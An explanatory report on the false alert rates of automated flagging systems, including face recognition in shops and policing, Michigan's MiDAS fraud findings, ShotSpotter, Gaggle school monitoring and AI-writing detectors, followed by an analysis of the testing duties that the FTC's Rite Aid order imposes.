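The shop starts with odds of 0.45 correct alerts for each false one. Its reviewer passes 95 percent of correct alerts and 30 percent of false ones, a ratio of about 3.2, which raises the odds to about 1.4. For nine in ten approaches to be justified, the odds must reach 9, which requires a ratio of 20. A reviewer who passes 95 percent of correct alerts would then have to pass fewer than 1 in 20 false ones. A reviewer who approves everything has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds at 0.45, even though the shop can truthfully say that a person checked every alert.

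Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, a second reviewer with the same pass rates would raise precision from 59 to about 82 percent. But both look at the same picture, and a customer who closely resembles a listed shoplifter is likely to fool them both. If the second reviewer passes everything the first passed, precision stays at 59 percent.

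### Why reviewers get the hardest cases

People are often poor at comparing the faces of strangers, and a flagging system makes the task harder by showing them only the close matches. The software does not flag about 9,985 of the shop's 9,995 innocent visits, because those customers do not look enough like anyone on the list, so the reviewer never sees these easy cases. The ten innocent customers the reviewer does see are the 1 in 1,000 who look most like a listed person.

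A guard can therefore be very good at telling strangers apart in general and still be useless at rejecting false alerts. Suppose he compares each innocent visitor with the most similar face on the list, and correctly rejects 99 percent of visitors but wrongly accepts the 1 percent who most resemble their match. If he judges likeness exactly as the software does, the ten false alerts all fall within that 1 percent, and he accepts every one. In practice, people and software judge faces somewhat differently, so review can catch some false alerts, but the guard's 99 percent rate is little help in predicting how many.

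Raising the threshold gives reviewers fewer false alerts, but the remaining ones are harder to recognise because the weaker resemblances have been removed. Reviewers also get little practice at rejecting matches. In the Met's 2026 deployments, about one alert in 190 was a confirmed false match, so an officer could work many shifts without seeing one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* also concludes that a "human in the loop" may be unable to correct the software's mistakes, because the software is often more accurate than the people checking it and its mistakes fall on difficult pairs of faces. The English Court of Appeal noted in the South Wales Police case that people misidentify faces too.

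### What happens when people check a match

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on the output of a system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. The software searched a large database of passport photos and returned a list of the faces most similar to the applicant's. Participants had to decide whether the applicant was on the list and, if so, which face it was. They were wrong more than half the time for adult faces and more than 60 percent of the time for children's faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, were 20 percentage points more accurate.

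These error rates include missing the right face as well as choosing a wrong one, so they cannot replace the 30 percent in the shop example. But passport photos are easier to compare than a frame from a shop's ceiling camera, because they are clear and taken from the front. The result for the officers suggests that handling many alerts won't by itself make a guard a good reviewer. The Federation of American Scientists lists poor staff training among the causes of the mistaken identifications at Rite Aid, and the regulator's order against the company covers training.

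People's judgments also shift when they know what the software decided. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely two photos were to show the same person. Some saw only the photos, and others also saw a label giving an earlier decision, supposedly made by a computer or another person. The label moved ratings a full step along the scale towards that decision. The effect was the same whether volunteers were told the decision came from a computer or a person, although they trusted human identification less.

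The volunteers could still tell matching from non-matching pairs as well as before, but the label changed how much resemblance they required before accepting a match. In the shop, every picture reaches the reviewer with the same implied label, "match", so a reviewer influenced by it will pass more correct alerts and more false ones. If the pass rate rose from 95 to 98 percent for correct alerts and from 30 to 45 percent for false ones, precision after review would fall from 59 percent to about 49 percent. The volunteers had nothing at stake, and a guard who fears an angry scene may be more cautious. Since the label did not make the volunteers look less carefully, telling staff to look harder may not help much.

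A deployer can test in its own shops, without the vendor's help, whether staff catch false matches. It can mix in test alerts with known answers, some correct and some pairing two different people, and record how many of each kind staff accept as matches. The two people have to look very alike, because rejecting obviously different faces doesn't show whether staff can tell similar ones apart.

### Officers checking live alerts in London

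The early Met trials also indicate how well officers filter alerts under real conditions. Fussey and Murray observed six of the trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Officers rejected 16 of the 42 matches as not credible and tried to stop the people in the other 26, but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 confirmed eight matches and showed that 14 were the wrong person.

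If all 16 rejections were right, the officers faced 30 false alerts with a known result and believed 14 of them, or 47 percent. Their check raised the share of matches that were correct from 21 percent to 36 percent, which was useful, but most of the people they stopped were still innocent. A reviewer in the example shop who passed 47 percent of false alerts would bring precision to about 48 percent.

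The Met's later results are far better, but the human check contributed little to the improvement. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Officers spoke to six of the ten people falsely flagged, so at least six false alerts got past any earlier check. Even if officers deliberately let the other four go, their judgment raised precision only from 99.5 to 99.7 percent. Ten cases are too few to say whether officers have become better or worse at catching false alerts since 2019.

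Establishing a person's identity is a much better check than comparing two pictures, but the police do it after they have stopped the person. Shop guards usually can't do it, so Rajah could clear his name only after he had left the shop.

### Searching for suspects after a crime

British police use face recognition far more often on old images than on live crowds. In an after-the-event search, they compare a picture from a crime, such as a CCTV frame, with stored photographs, and the software returns possible matches. A trained operator looks at these and passes any that seem right to the investigating officer, who is supposed to check them again and weigh the other evidence.

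HMICFRS, the inspectorate for police forces in England and Wales, published its findings on facial recognition searches in November 2026. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match. The inspectors found that officers in some cases "placed excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". Forces also failed to record some of their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record explaining why. The finding about excessive reliance doesn't give a rate, and the missing records make one hard to calculate.

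The 74 percent is not a success rate either. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that these searches cover more than 19 million custody photos. With a false match rate of one in a million comparisons, each search would turn up about 19 innocent faces on average. If the culprit has never been in custody, every candidate is innocent and the operator has to reject them all.

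Wilding and Boffey found that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Returning more candidates gives reviewers more to check, which can be reasonable if investigators reliably discard the wrong ones. Police leaders have expressed confidence that training and manual safeguards protect the public from the bias, but the inspectors' finding about excessive reliance is evidence against that.

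The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted. Choudhury's case shows how a photo from one mistaken arrest can lead to another. The police had his picture only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. They now have a second photo of him, and he fears it will lead to more arrests.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

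As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to mistaken face recognition matches. Most of those arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She could not pay her bills and lost her home.

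The nine documented wrong arrests are a minimum, because a case can be counted only if someone discovers both that the arrest was wrong and that it began with a face search. The gaps that HMICFRS found in British records would hide that link. Nine is a small number compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police alone made from face recognition in the first five years they used it, but these figures can't give an error rate because the number of undocumented wrong arrests is unknown.

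The known cases are evidence of how human checks have failed. A detective with a possible match may show the suspect's picture to a witness. If the witness agrees, that looks like independent confirmation. But the software flagged the suspect because he resembles the culprit, so even an honest witness may well make the same mistake. The Federation of American Scientists adds that officers' suggestive remarks have sometimes led witnesses to confirm a match.

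Evidence unrelated to the face is much more useful, such as where the suspect was that day or whether anything else connects him with the crime. Police arrested Gatlin without any such evidence. Officers investigating a carjacking detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the woman they were looking for was not pregnant.

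## Flags that nobody can prove right or wrong

Police could have used surveillance footage to establish that Porcha Woodruff was not the carjacker, and an identity document usually shows whether a camera has identified the right person. Both kinds of evidence are independent of the system and can establish the ground truth for an alert, meaning whether the alert was right. Nobody can calculate a system's error rate without ground truth, because they would not know which alerts to count as mistakes.

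For many systems, the facts that would show whether a flag is right are expensive to find or no longer exist by the time anyone looks. A flag is false if independent evidence shows that the person did not do what the system suspected. It is unconfirmed if evidence could settle the matter but nobody has found any. It is unfalsifiable if neither the accused person nor the deployer has any realistic way to show that it is wrong. Vendors' error rates often count only the flags that someone has shown to be false, and the rates can change greatly depending on how one treats the rest.

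### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Fast Enterprises, a private software company, built it for the state. According to Bridge Michigan (2021), the $52 million system was designed to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review from the claims process. In tens of thousands of cases, MiDAS decided that a claimant had committed fraud without any staff involvement.

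One common error arose because employers reported pay by the quarter and the agency averaged it over the whole period. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Her average is $500 a week, so she appears to have worked throughout her claim and hidden the income. A fault in importing data made the problem worse. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* cites records showing that the system often accused people without having all the information it needed.

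The 93 percent comes from an early review. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the state re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found that 20,965 were not fraudulent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers many more cases. It reports that the agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone, and 44 percent of another 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator. So 93 percent is too high for the whole period, but the computer alone was still wrong far more often than right, and investigators also missed many of its errors.

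When the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed a fraud determination, it had not always established what happened. Its earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers cases in which staff had played some part. Averaged wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of pay, which employers often failed to do. Some of those claimants may have worked while drawing benefits, but there was not enough evidence to tell. The agency was right to stop treating an unconfirmed flag as a finding of fraud.

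Fraud also requires intent, which wage records don't show. The agency said that in most of its reversals, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The agency can calculate an overpayment once the weekly figures arrive, but to judge intent, somebody has to ask the claimant. In the progress report, 15 percent of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

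Investigation could thus have established the truth in many MiDAS cases, and the agency did not need to investigate 60,000 of them to discover the problem. If 85 percent of findings could not be upheld, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly have contained between 75 and 95 such findings. A few investigators could have checked that many before the agency collected any penalties. (A sample of flagged cases would not have revealed the frauds that MiDAS missed.) Where the facts can be found, a duty to test can require the deployer to find them for a random sample of flags.

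The courts took much longer. In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement that stopped the state from collecting money until staff had reviewed and upheld each case (Associated Press, 2017). The main class action, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, ended seven years later. Carr puts the settlement at $20 million for about 3,000 people (*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

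### Gunshots that leave no trace

ShotSpotter, a product of the American company SoundThinking, uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire. Software picks out bangs that could be shots, the company's staff listen to the recording, and the police receive an alert with a location, ideally within a minute. The alert does not identify anyone, but officers who go to the location may stop whoever they find there.

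According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), Chicago police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. They recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1 percent of all alerts, or 10.9 percent of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

An alert without physical evidence is unconfirmed, but it may still be correct. A gunman can pick up his shell casings, witnesses can leave, and officers may arrive late or have little time to search. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking is right to object to the conclusion that about 90 percent of the alerts were false.

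SoundThinking calls the alert "digital evidence" that someone fired a gun. But if an alert were enough to confirm gunfire, every alert would count as correct. The recording has some value as evidence if an independent expert listens to it, but fireworks can sound very like gunfire, so establishing whether someone fired a gun requires evidence from outside the system.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* sorts the department's ShotSpotter alerts from June 2023 into those that officers confirmed, those they found to be false and those they could not resolve. Northeastern University's *The mystery of AI gunshot detection accuracy is finally unraveling* reports that San Jose, California, has published similar figures for a rival system from Flock Safety.

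| | Confirmed gunfire | Found to be false | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 (940 alerts) | 13% | 5% | 82% |
| San Jose, first four months of 2023 pilot (123 alerts) | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| San Jose, after Flock recalibrated its sensors | 81% | 7% | 12% |

Between 13 and 95 percent of New York's alerts were correct, depending on how many of the unresolved ones were real shootings. San Jose's range after recalibration is much narrower, from 81 to 93 percent. The difference may partly reflect what each city accepts as confirmation, but San Jose's figures suggest that a large unresolved share is not inevitable.

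How an organisation counts unresolved alerts can determine whether a vendor meets its contract. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024 and later asked for proposals for a gunshot detection system with 95 percent accuracy, according to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*. If accuracy means the share of alerts that are correct, a system with New York's June figures would just meet that target if unresolved alerts counted as correct, but miss it by 82 percentage points if they counted as incorrect.

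SoundThinking's accuracy figure of 97 percent has the same weakness. Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy the company hired to audit the figure, explains in *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) that the count of errors relies on police departments reporting them. On that basis, 0.36 percent of alerts between 2019 and 2021 were false. When Edgeworth excluded departments that seldom report errors, accuracy fell by less than 1 percent. But even a diligent department can report only the errors it discovers, and New York's officers reached a conclusion about fewer than one alert in five. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) also say this way of producing accuracy figures lacks scientific rigour.

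New York's contract did not measure false alerts. It defined performance as the number of alerts divided by the sum of alerts and shootings that the system missed or wrongly dismissed. In Manhattan in February 2022 there were 105 alerts and 30 such shootings, which gave a score of 78 percent against a target of 90 percent. If SoundThinking had sent another 165 alerts for firecrackers that month, it would have met the target.

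The police department rejected confirmed shootings as a measure of performance, arguing that evidence sometimes turns up after officers leave the scene. That is plausible, but the department did not record later discoveries, so nobody could check how often this happened.

Unconfirmed alerts can also make people look suspicious long after the noise. Chicago's inspector general sampled 72 reports of police stops that mentioned ShotSpotter without a matching alert number. In ten of them, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping someone or for what they did during the stop. If many of those alerts were fireworks, police were treating residents as suspicious partly because of false alerts that no record would identify as false.

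A deployer can partly solve this problem by running tests in which it knows the source of each noise. It can fire guns and set off fireworks at known times and places, under safe conditions, and record which noises produce alerts. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) argues that developers of such methods are supposed to carry out validation testing and error rate analysis, and that SoundThinking has largely ignored this process. However, staged noises cannot reproduce everything that happens on a city street. For live alerts, accuracy can honestly be reported only as a range, which the deployer can narrow by investigating a random sample of alerts far more thoroughly than a patrol normally would.

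### Alerts about what pupils write

Some American schools use software from a company called Gaggle to scan what pupils write and store in their school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Officials there judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says that trained staff remove false positives before schools see an alert, so these would be the alerts left after a human check.

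"Non-issue" is an official's judgment, and often there is no independent fact to check it against. Suppose a girl writes that she wants to die, a counsellor talks to her, and nothing happens. The alert may have saved her life, or she may never have been in danger. Lawrence's officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. They may well be right about many of them, but when an intervention works, the harm that would have proved it necessary never happens.

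Schools can also define success so broadly that no alert fails. In a single year, Gaggle issued alerts about almost 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about a tenth of the district's enrolment. One had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* quotes a school counsellor who welcomes such alerts as a chance to get to know a pupil. Those conversations may do some good, but if an alert about a harmless story counts as useful, it is hard to imagine an alert that would count as a mistake.

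The consequences can be much worse than a chat. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old whose friends had teased her about her complexion and called her Mexican joked online that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. The message contained the sort of words the software looks for, but as with Charles County's toy pistols, whether the alert was correct depends on what the system is meant to find. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment".

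In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged work from a photography class as suspected nudity and automatically deleted the pictures from the students' accounts. The students could show that the alarm was false only because some of them had kept copies. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. A group of current and former students has sued the district over the surveillance.

A district can make these judgments easier to test by writing a definition of a false alert before it switches the software on. It can then have two people separately classify the same sample of alerts. If one calls 30 percent of them false and the other 60 percent, any single error rate the district publishes will depend mostly on who judged the alerts. Lurye notes that vendors keep such rates private, so the public will not learn them unless schools count the false alerts themselves.

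### Essays with no source to find

An accusation of AI writing is even harder to disprove. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) draws on a decade of building plagiarism software. A disciplinary hearing can look at a copied paragraph's source and publication date, but text from a chatbot has no source to find, and a detector gives only a score.

The meaning of the score is not obvious. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that an instructor who reads "98% AI-generated" might take it as the probability that a chatbot wrote the essay, the probability that the student used one at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks artificial. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) adds that detectors do not separate fully AI-written prose from AI-assisted prose in one score. A student who used a chatbot to tidy her English, as some courses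 allow, could therefore look the same as one who had it write everything.

When Turnitin launched its detector in April 2023, the company claimed a false positive rate of 1 percent. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) estimates that, at that rate, about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022 would have been wrongly flagged. Vanderbilt switched the detector off in August 2023. It also objected that Turnitin gave no detailed information about how the tool works.

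Washington State University made the same calculation before it cancelled its detector in February 2026. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that the university had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term and estimated almost 1,500 false flags. That is probably an overestimate, because the 1 percent rate applies only to work that students wrote themselves. Students wrote nearly all their own work in 2022, before ChatGPT spread, but not in later years.

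If AI use is common, most flags may well be correct. Suppose chatbots wrote 300 out of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 240 essays correctly and seven wrongly, a precision of 97 percent. The example shop's precision was only 31 percent because its base rate was much lower. If chatbots wrote only 20 of the essays, the detector's precision would be about 62 percent. The university does not know how many essays chatbots wrote, so it cannot tell which of these figures is closer to the truth.

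Even at 97 percent, the seven innocent students have no equivalent of the passport that Warren Rajah could send in. They can show drafts or answer questions about their essays, which may persuade a fair-minded lecturer, but some honest students keep no drafts and some dishonest ones can fake them. An innocent student can offer nothing as conclusive as a guilty student's confession. The risk of a false flag also builds up over a degree. A student who hands in 40 essays has a 33 percent chance of at least one false flag if errors fall at random, and a higher chance if her style resembles a chatbot's.

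Researchers can still measure false positive rates by testing detectors on essays written before ChatGPT, which can be treated as human-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) does this with application essays and two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. Both had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted. GPTZero's rose only modestly when "mixed" counted, but about tenfold when the required confidence was lowered as well. What a university counts as a flag can therefore matter more than the vendor's headline figure.

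False positive rates also depend on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares several on the same academic texts from 2018 to 2022 and finds rates from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. The worst detectors were those that rely on how predictable each word is, since they often mistake non-native speakers' writing for a machine's. Goldbach cites a well-known test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of 91 essays by non-native speakers. *Who Wrote This?* cautions that the test dates from 2023 and its results may not hold for current systems. The newer results support that caution for the best detectors, but also show that bad ones still exist. The US Federal Trade Commission has already acted against one vendor, Workado, over its accuracy claims.

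However, results from old essays cannot settle a new case. They show how often a detector flags human writing from before 2023, but students' writing may have changed since, partly because students now read so much chatbot prose. A low false positive rate across the whole student body also doesn't show whether a particular student was wrongly flagged. At Washington State, a third of the AI cases that reached hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. Those outcomes don't show that a third of the students were innocent or that the rest were guilty.

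Universities differ in how they treat AI-writing detectors. Yale's teaching centre does not endorse them, and Cornell's guidance calls them unlikely to provide a workable solution. Austin Peay State University's *Generative AI Resources* still directs staff to Turnitin, but as one part of a review that includes talking to the student. Even when nobody can disprove a flag, a testing duty can require the deployer to measure how the detector performs on writing of known origin, including supervised work by its own current students. The score would still not be proof, so a rule against punishing anyone on the score alone is also needed.

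A university can also set work that leaves better evidence. Vanderbilt suggests having students write in class, and Goldbach would have universities assess both the finished essay and how students develop and defend their work.

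## A duty to test before use: the Rite Aid order

According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition for eight years without measuring the system's errors before relying on it. The FTC filed a complaint and a proposed settlement in December 2023. Its final order, issued in March 2024, sets out what Rite Aid would have to test, record and disclose before using such a system again.

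### What the FTC alleged

Rite Aid used face recognition from two vendors in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The FTC's complaint (2023) alleged that the company put at least tens of thousands of people on its watchlist, trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely. Staff took the pictures from security cameras, phones, identity cards and photographs of video screens, and many were poor. Rite Aid's picture-quality rules required even lighting and no glasses, but staff regularly broke them. One employee told a vendor that most of the images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst.

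The first vendor's contract gave no warranty of accuracy and disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifications. The FTC says Rite Aid never asked this vendor whether anyone had tested the software, and did not measure false alerts during a pilot in a few stores. By the time Rite Aid changed vendors, it knew or should have known that the first system produced many false alerts. It still did not ask for or receive test results for the second system.

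Alerts went to employees' phones with two pictures and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the system's confidence score, so an employee could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed the threshold. Staff were supposed to call out the listed person's name first, but by July 2020 most entries had no full name, and many had no name at all. Some employees also went further than instructed. When the instruction was only to observe the customer or offer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing.

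Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case they called the police about a Black woman, although properly comparing her face with the watchlist picture would have shown the mistake. They later described the picture as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the complaint's face recognition allegations, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. The company said the allegations concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores.

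### Errors visible in Rite Aid's own records

One picture on the watchlist set off more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 stores across the United States. Nearly all of these alerts must have been false, because one person could not have made all those visits. Staff still asked customers to leave because of matches to that picture.

In May 2020, Rite Aid employees in the Bronx uploaded a picture that caused more than 1,000 alerts by July. Over 99 percent of those alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. The picture accounted for nearly 5 percent of the chain's alerts in that period, so there must have been roughly 20,000 in total.

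Checking whether a match is correct is often difficult, but store locations were enough to reveal some of Rite Aid's errors. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 2,000 alerts occurred so close in time to an alert for the same picture in a distant store that one person could not plausibly have caused both. Rite Aid could have found these by sorting its alerts by picture, time and store, without access to the model or help from the vendor. This method finds only some of the errors, because it misses false matches in a city where the person could plausibly have been.

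The first vendor's system had no way to record whether an alert was right. The second let staff mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and they recorded thousands of false alerts in those eight months. But they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts, even though company policy required them to record one for every alert. Rite Aid therefore had plenty of evidence that its system made mistakes but could not calculate how often.

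The FTC also alleged that Black, Asian, Latino and women customers were especially likely to be harmed. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face recognition were in other areas, so stores in those other areas were about six times as likely to have the system. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. This evidence is indirect because Rite Aid had never counted its errors by group.

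### Why a failure to test can be an unfair practice

The FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and does not mention testing. It called Rite Aid's use of the system unfair rather than deceptive. A deception case would have been awkward, since Rite Aid had told its customers nothing about the system. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

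The complaint describes in detail how staff followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their children and turned them away without their medicines. Customers could hardly avoid the system, because Rite Aid had told its employees not to reveal it. The FTC spent only one sentence asserting that the system's benefits did not outweigh the harm, and did not estimate how much theft it had prevented. A court might well have wanted an estimate, because a retailer can argue that less theft means lower prices and safer shops.

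The duty to test comes from how the FTC defined the unfair practice: using face recognition without "reasonable steps" to address the risk of false alerts, rather than using it at all. Those steps included testing the system before use, using decent pictures, training staff and monitoring results. On this approach, a vendor's disclaimer does not excuse the deployer. The disclaimer may stop Rite Aid from recovering its losses from the vendor, but customers never agreed to it, and the buyer has more reason to check a product that its vendor won't vouch for.

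It is less clear how much testing would have been enough. The FTC criticised Rite Aid for failing to take reasonable steps to "test, assess, measure, document, or inquire about" accuracy before deployment. Rite Aid had allegedly done none of these things, so the FTC did not need to say whether only asking a vendor for good test results would suffice. The order, however, requires Rite Aid to carry out tests.

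### What the order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. After that, the company may use it only under a written programme of tests and safeguards. The order does not ban other biometric surveillance, such as software that recognises people by their voice or the way they walk, but Rite Aid may use it only under the same programme.

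Before using a system and at least once a year afterwards, Rite Aid must assess in writing how wrong outputs could harm customers. It must consider what staff are likely to do after a wrong alert, whether earlier tests took place in similar conditions, how the cameras affect accuracy, and whether customers can avoid the system and still use the shop. The assessment must also cover where the model's training data came from, how closely it resembles the pictures the shop will use, and how well it represents the shop's customers by race, sex, age and disability.

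A shop cannot find out most of this for itself, so Rite Aid's contracts must oblige its vendors to supply all the information needed for the assessment. The order does not bind the vendors directly. A vendor can still keep its training data secret, but then it cannot sell to Rite Aid. A chain with thousands of stores can insist on such a clause more easily than a corner shop. The order does not mention access to the model's code or weights.

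Rite Aid must also run its own tests before deployment and at least once every 12 months, using people who have expressly consented. Test conditions must closely match real use, including the cameras and the role of staff. The tests must check outputs against evidence independent of the system, such as an official identity document, to measure how often they are wrong. They must also identify the causes of errors and measure any statistically significant differences between demographic groups. Because the tests include staff, they could reveal problems like the mix-up over Warren Rajah at Sainsbury's.

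The order also covers the watchlist. Rite Aid must have a reasonable basis for adding each person, a requirement that might have kept Byron Long off the list at B&M. It must review the list at least monthly and remove any picture linked to two or more wrong outputs. Rite Aid would have removed the Bronx picture at the first review if staff had recorded at least two of its false alerts.

Once a system is running, Rite Aid must record whether it found each output to be wrong and what staff did in response. Two thirds of the earlier alerts had no recorded outcome. The new records would include outcomes and show how many innocent people staff had approached. Rite Aid must also train staff every year, including on the tendency to trust a machine's answer and look for evidence that confirms it.

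The order requires that customers be able to find out about the system and challenge it. Rite Aid must post clear notices in every store. It must also write to people it adds to the watchlist, and to anyone against whom it takes a potentially harmful action because of an output, unless safety concerns or the nature of the incident prevent this. Notices about an action must give the time and place of the output, the action taken and a way to complain. Rite Aid then has seven days to acknowledge a complaint and another 30 to say whether the output was wrong and how it reached that conclusion. Under such a rule, a shopper like Clayton, who got no answer from Facewatch, would have had one within 37 days of complaining.

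Finally, the order bars Rite Aid from using a system without "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that its outputs "are likely to be accurate". Even with that evidence, Rite Aid must stop using the system if it has reason to believe that wrong outputs risk causing people substantial harm and it cannot promptly eliminate the risk.

### What "likely to be accurate" means

The order does not put a number on "likely". The most natural reading is that an alert must be more likely right than wrong, so a system's precision must be above 50 percent. On that reading, the example shop's system would fail, because its precision is 31 percent.

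The wording also allows a more lenient reading. The order counts misses as inaccurate outputs, which suggests that not issuing an alert could be an output too. On that reading, about 99.9 percent of the shop system's outputs would be accurate, because it averages about ten false alerts and half a miss per 10,000 visits.

That reading would make the rule almost meaningless, and it does not fit the rest of the order. Rite Aid would have to record a finding for every customer who walked past without triggering an alert. The FTC's complaint also uses the same phrase specifically about alerts, saying Rite Aid had no reasonable basis to believe that "any given match alert was likely to be accurate". Precision is therefore the better reading, with misses measured separately. The case settled, so no court had to choose between the two readings.

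A test on volunteers cannot measure this precision directly. Suppose the shop recruits 1,000 volunteers, puts half of them on a test watchlist and has everyone walk past the camera 20 times. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate as before, the system gives 9,000 correct alerts and ten false ones, a precision of 99.9 percent. This is far higher than the precision in the shop because people on the list make half the walks in the test but only one in 2,000 real visits.

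The shop therefore has to combine the sensitivity and false positive rate from the test with a separate estimate of the base rate. It could get a good estimate by running the system on real customers for a few weeks without acting on the alerts, but the order's consent requirement appears to rule that out. Theft reports and guards' records of returning offenders would give a rougher estimate.

A rough estimate can be enough. Suppose the shop knows only that people on its list make between one and ten visits a week.

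| False positive rate | Precision with one listed visit a week | Precision with ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 99% |

The system fails the 50 percent standard at a rate of 1 in 1,000, whatever the true number of visits, and passes easily at 1 in 100,000. The shop needs a better estimate of that number only if the rate falls between the two.

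The consent requirement may also prevent Rite Aid from testing with its real watchlist, because suspected shoplifters are unlikely to let the company use their pictures. If the order requires their consent, Rite Aid would have to make a substitute list from volunteers' pictures. To reveal the problems that the FTC described, that list would have to be as long as the real one, because longer lists bring more false alerts, and its pictures would have to be just as blurry.

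A system can also pass overall but fail for one group. Suppose the shop cuts its false positive rate to 0.03 percent, so it gets three false alerts a week alongside its 4.5 correct ones. Precision is then 60 percent overall. But the ethnic group in the earlier example has four times the false positive rate of everyone else, so precision is about 38 percent for that group and 71 percent for other customers. The order requires Rite Aid to measure such differences, but doesn't specify whether outputs must be "likely to be accurate" for each group separately.

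Passing the 50 percent standard would not be enough if staff threw out everyone the system flagged. At 60 percent precision, the shop would still eject three innocent customers a week, and the order's rule on substantial harm could require it to stop using the system. The shop might be able to keep using it if staff only watched the people flagged.

### Whom the order binds now

Rite Aid closed its last 89 stores after filing for bankruptcy for the second time in less than two years (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). The ban on face recognition would have lasted until March 2029, so the company never got to use the technology under the testing programme. The case therefore provides no evidence of how well the programme works or what it costs.

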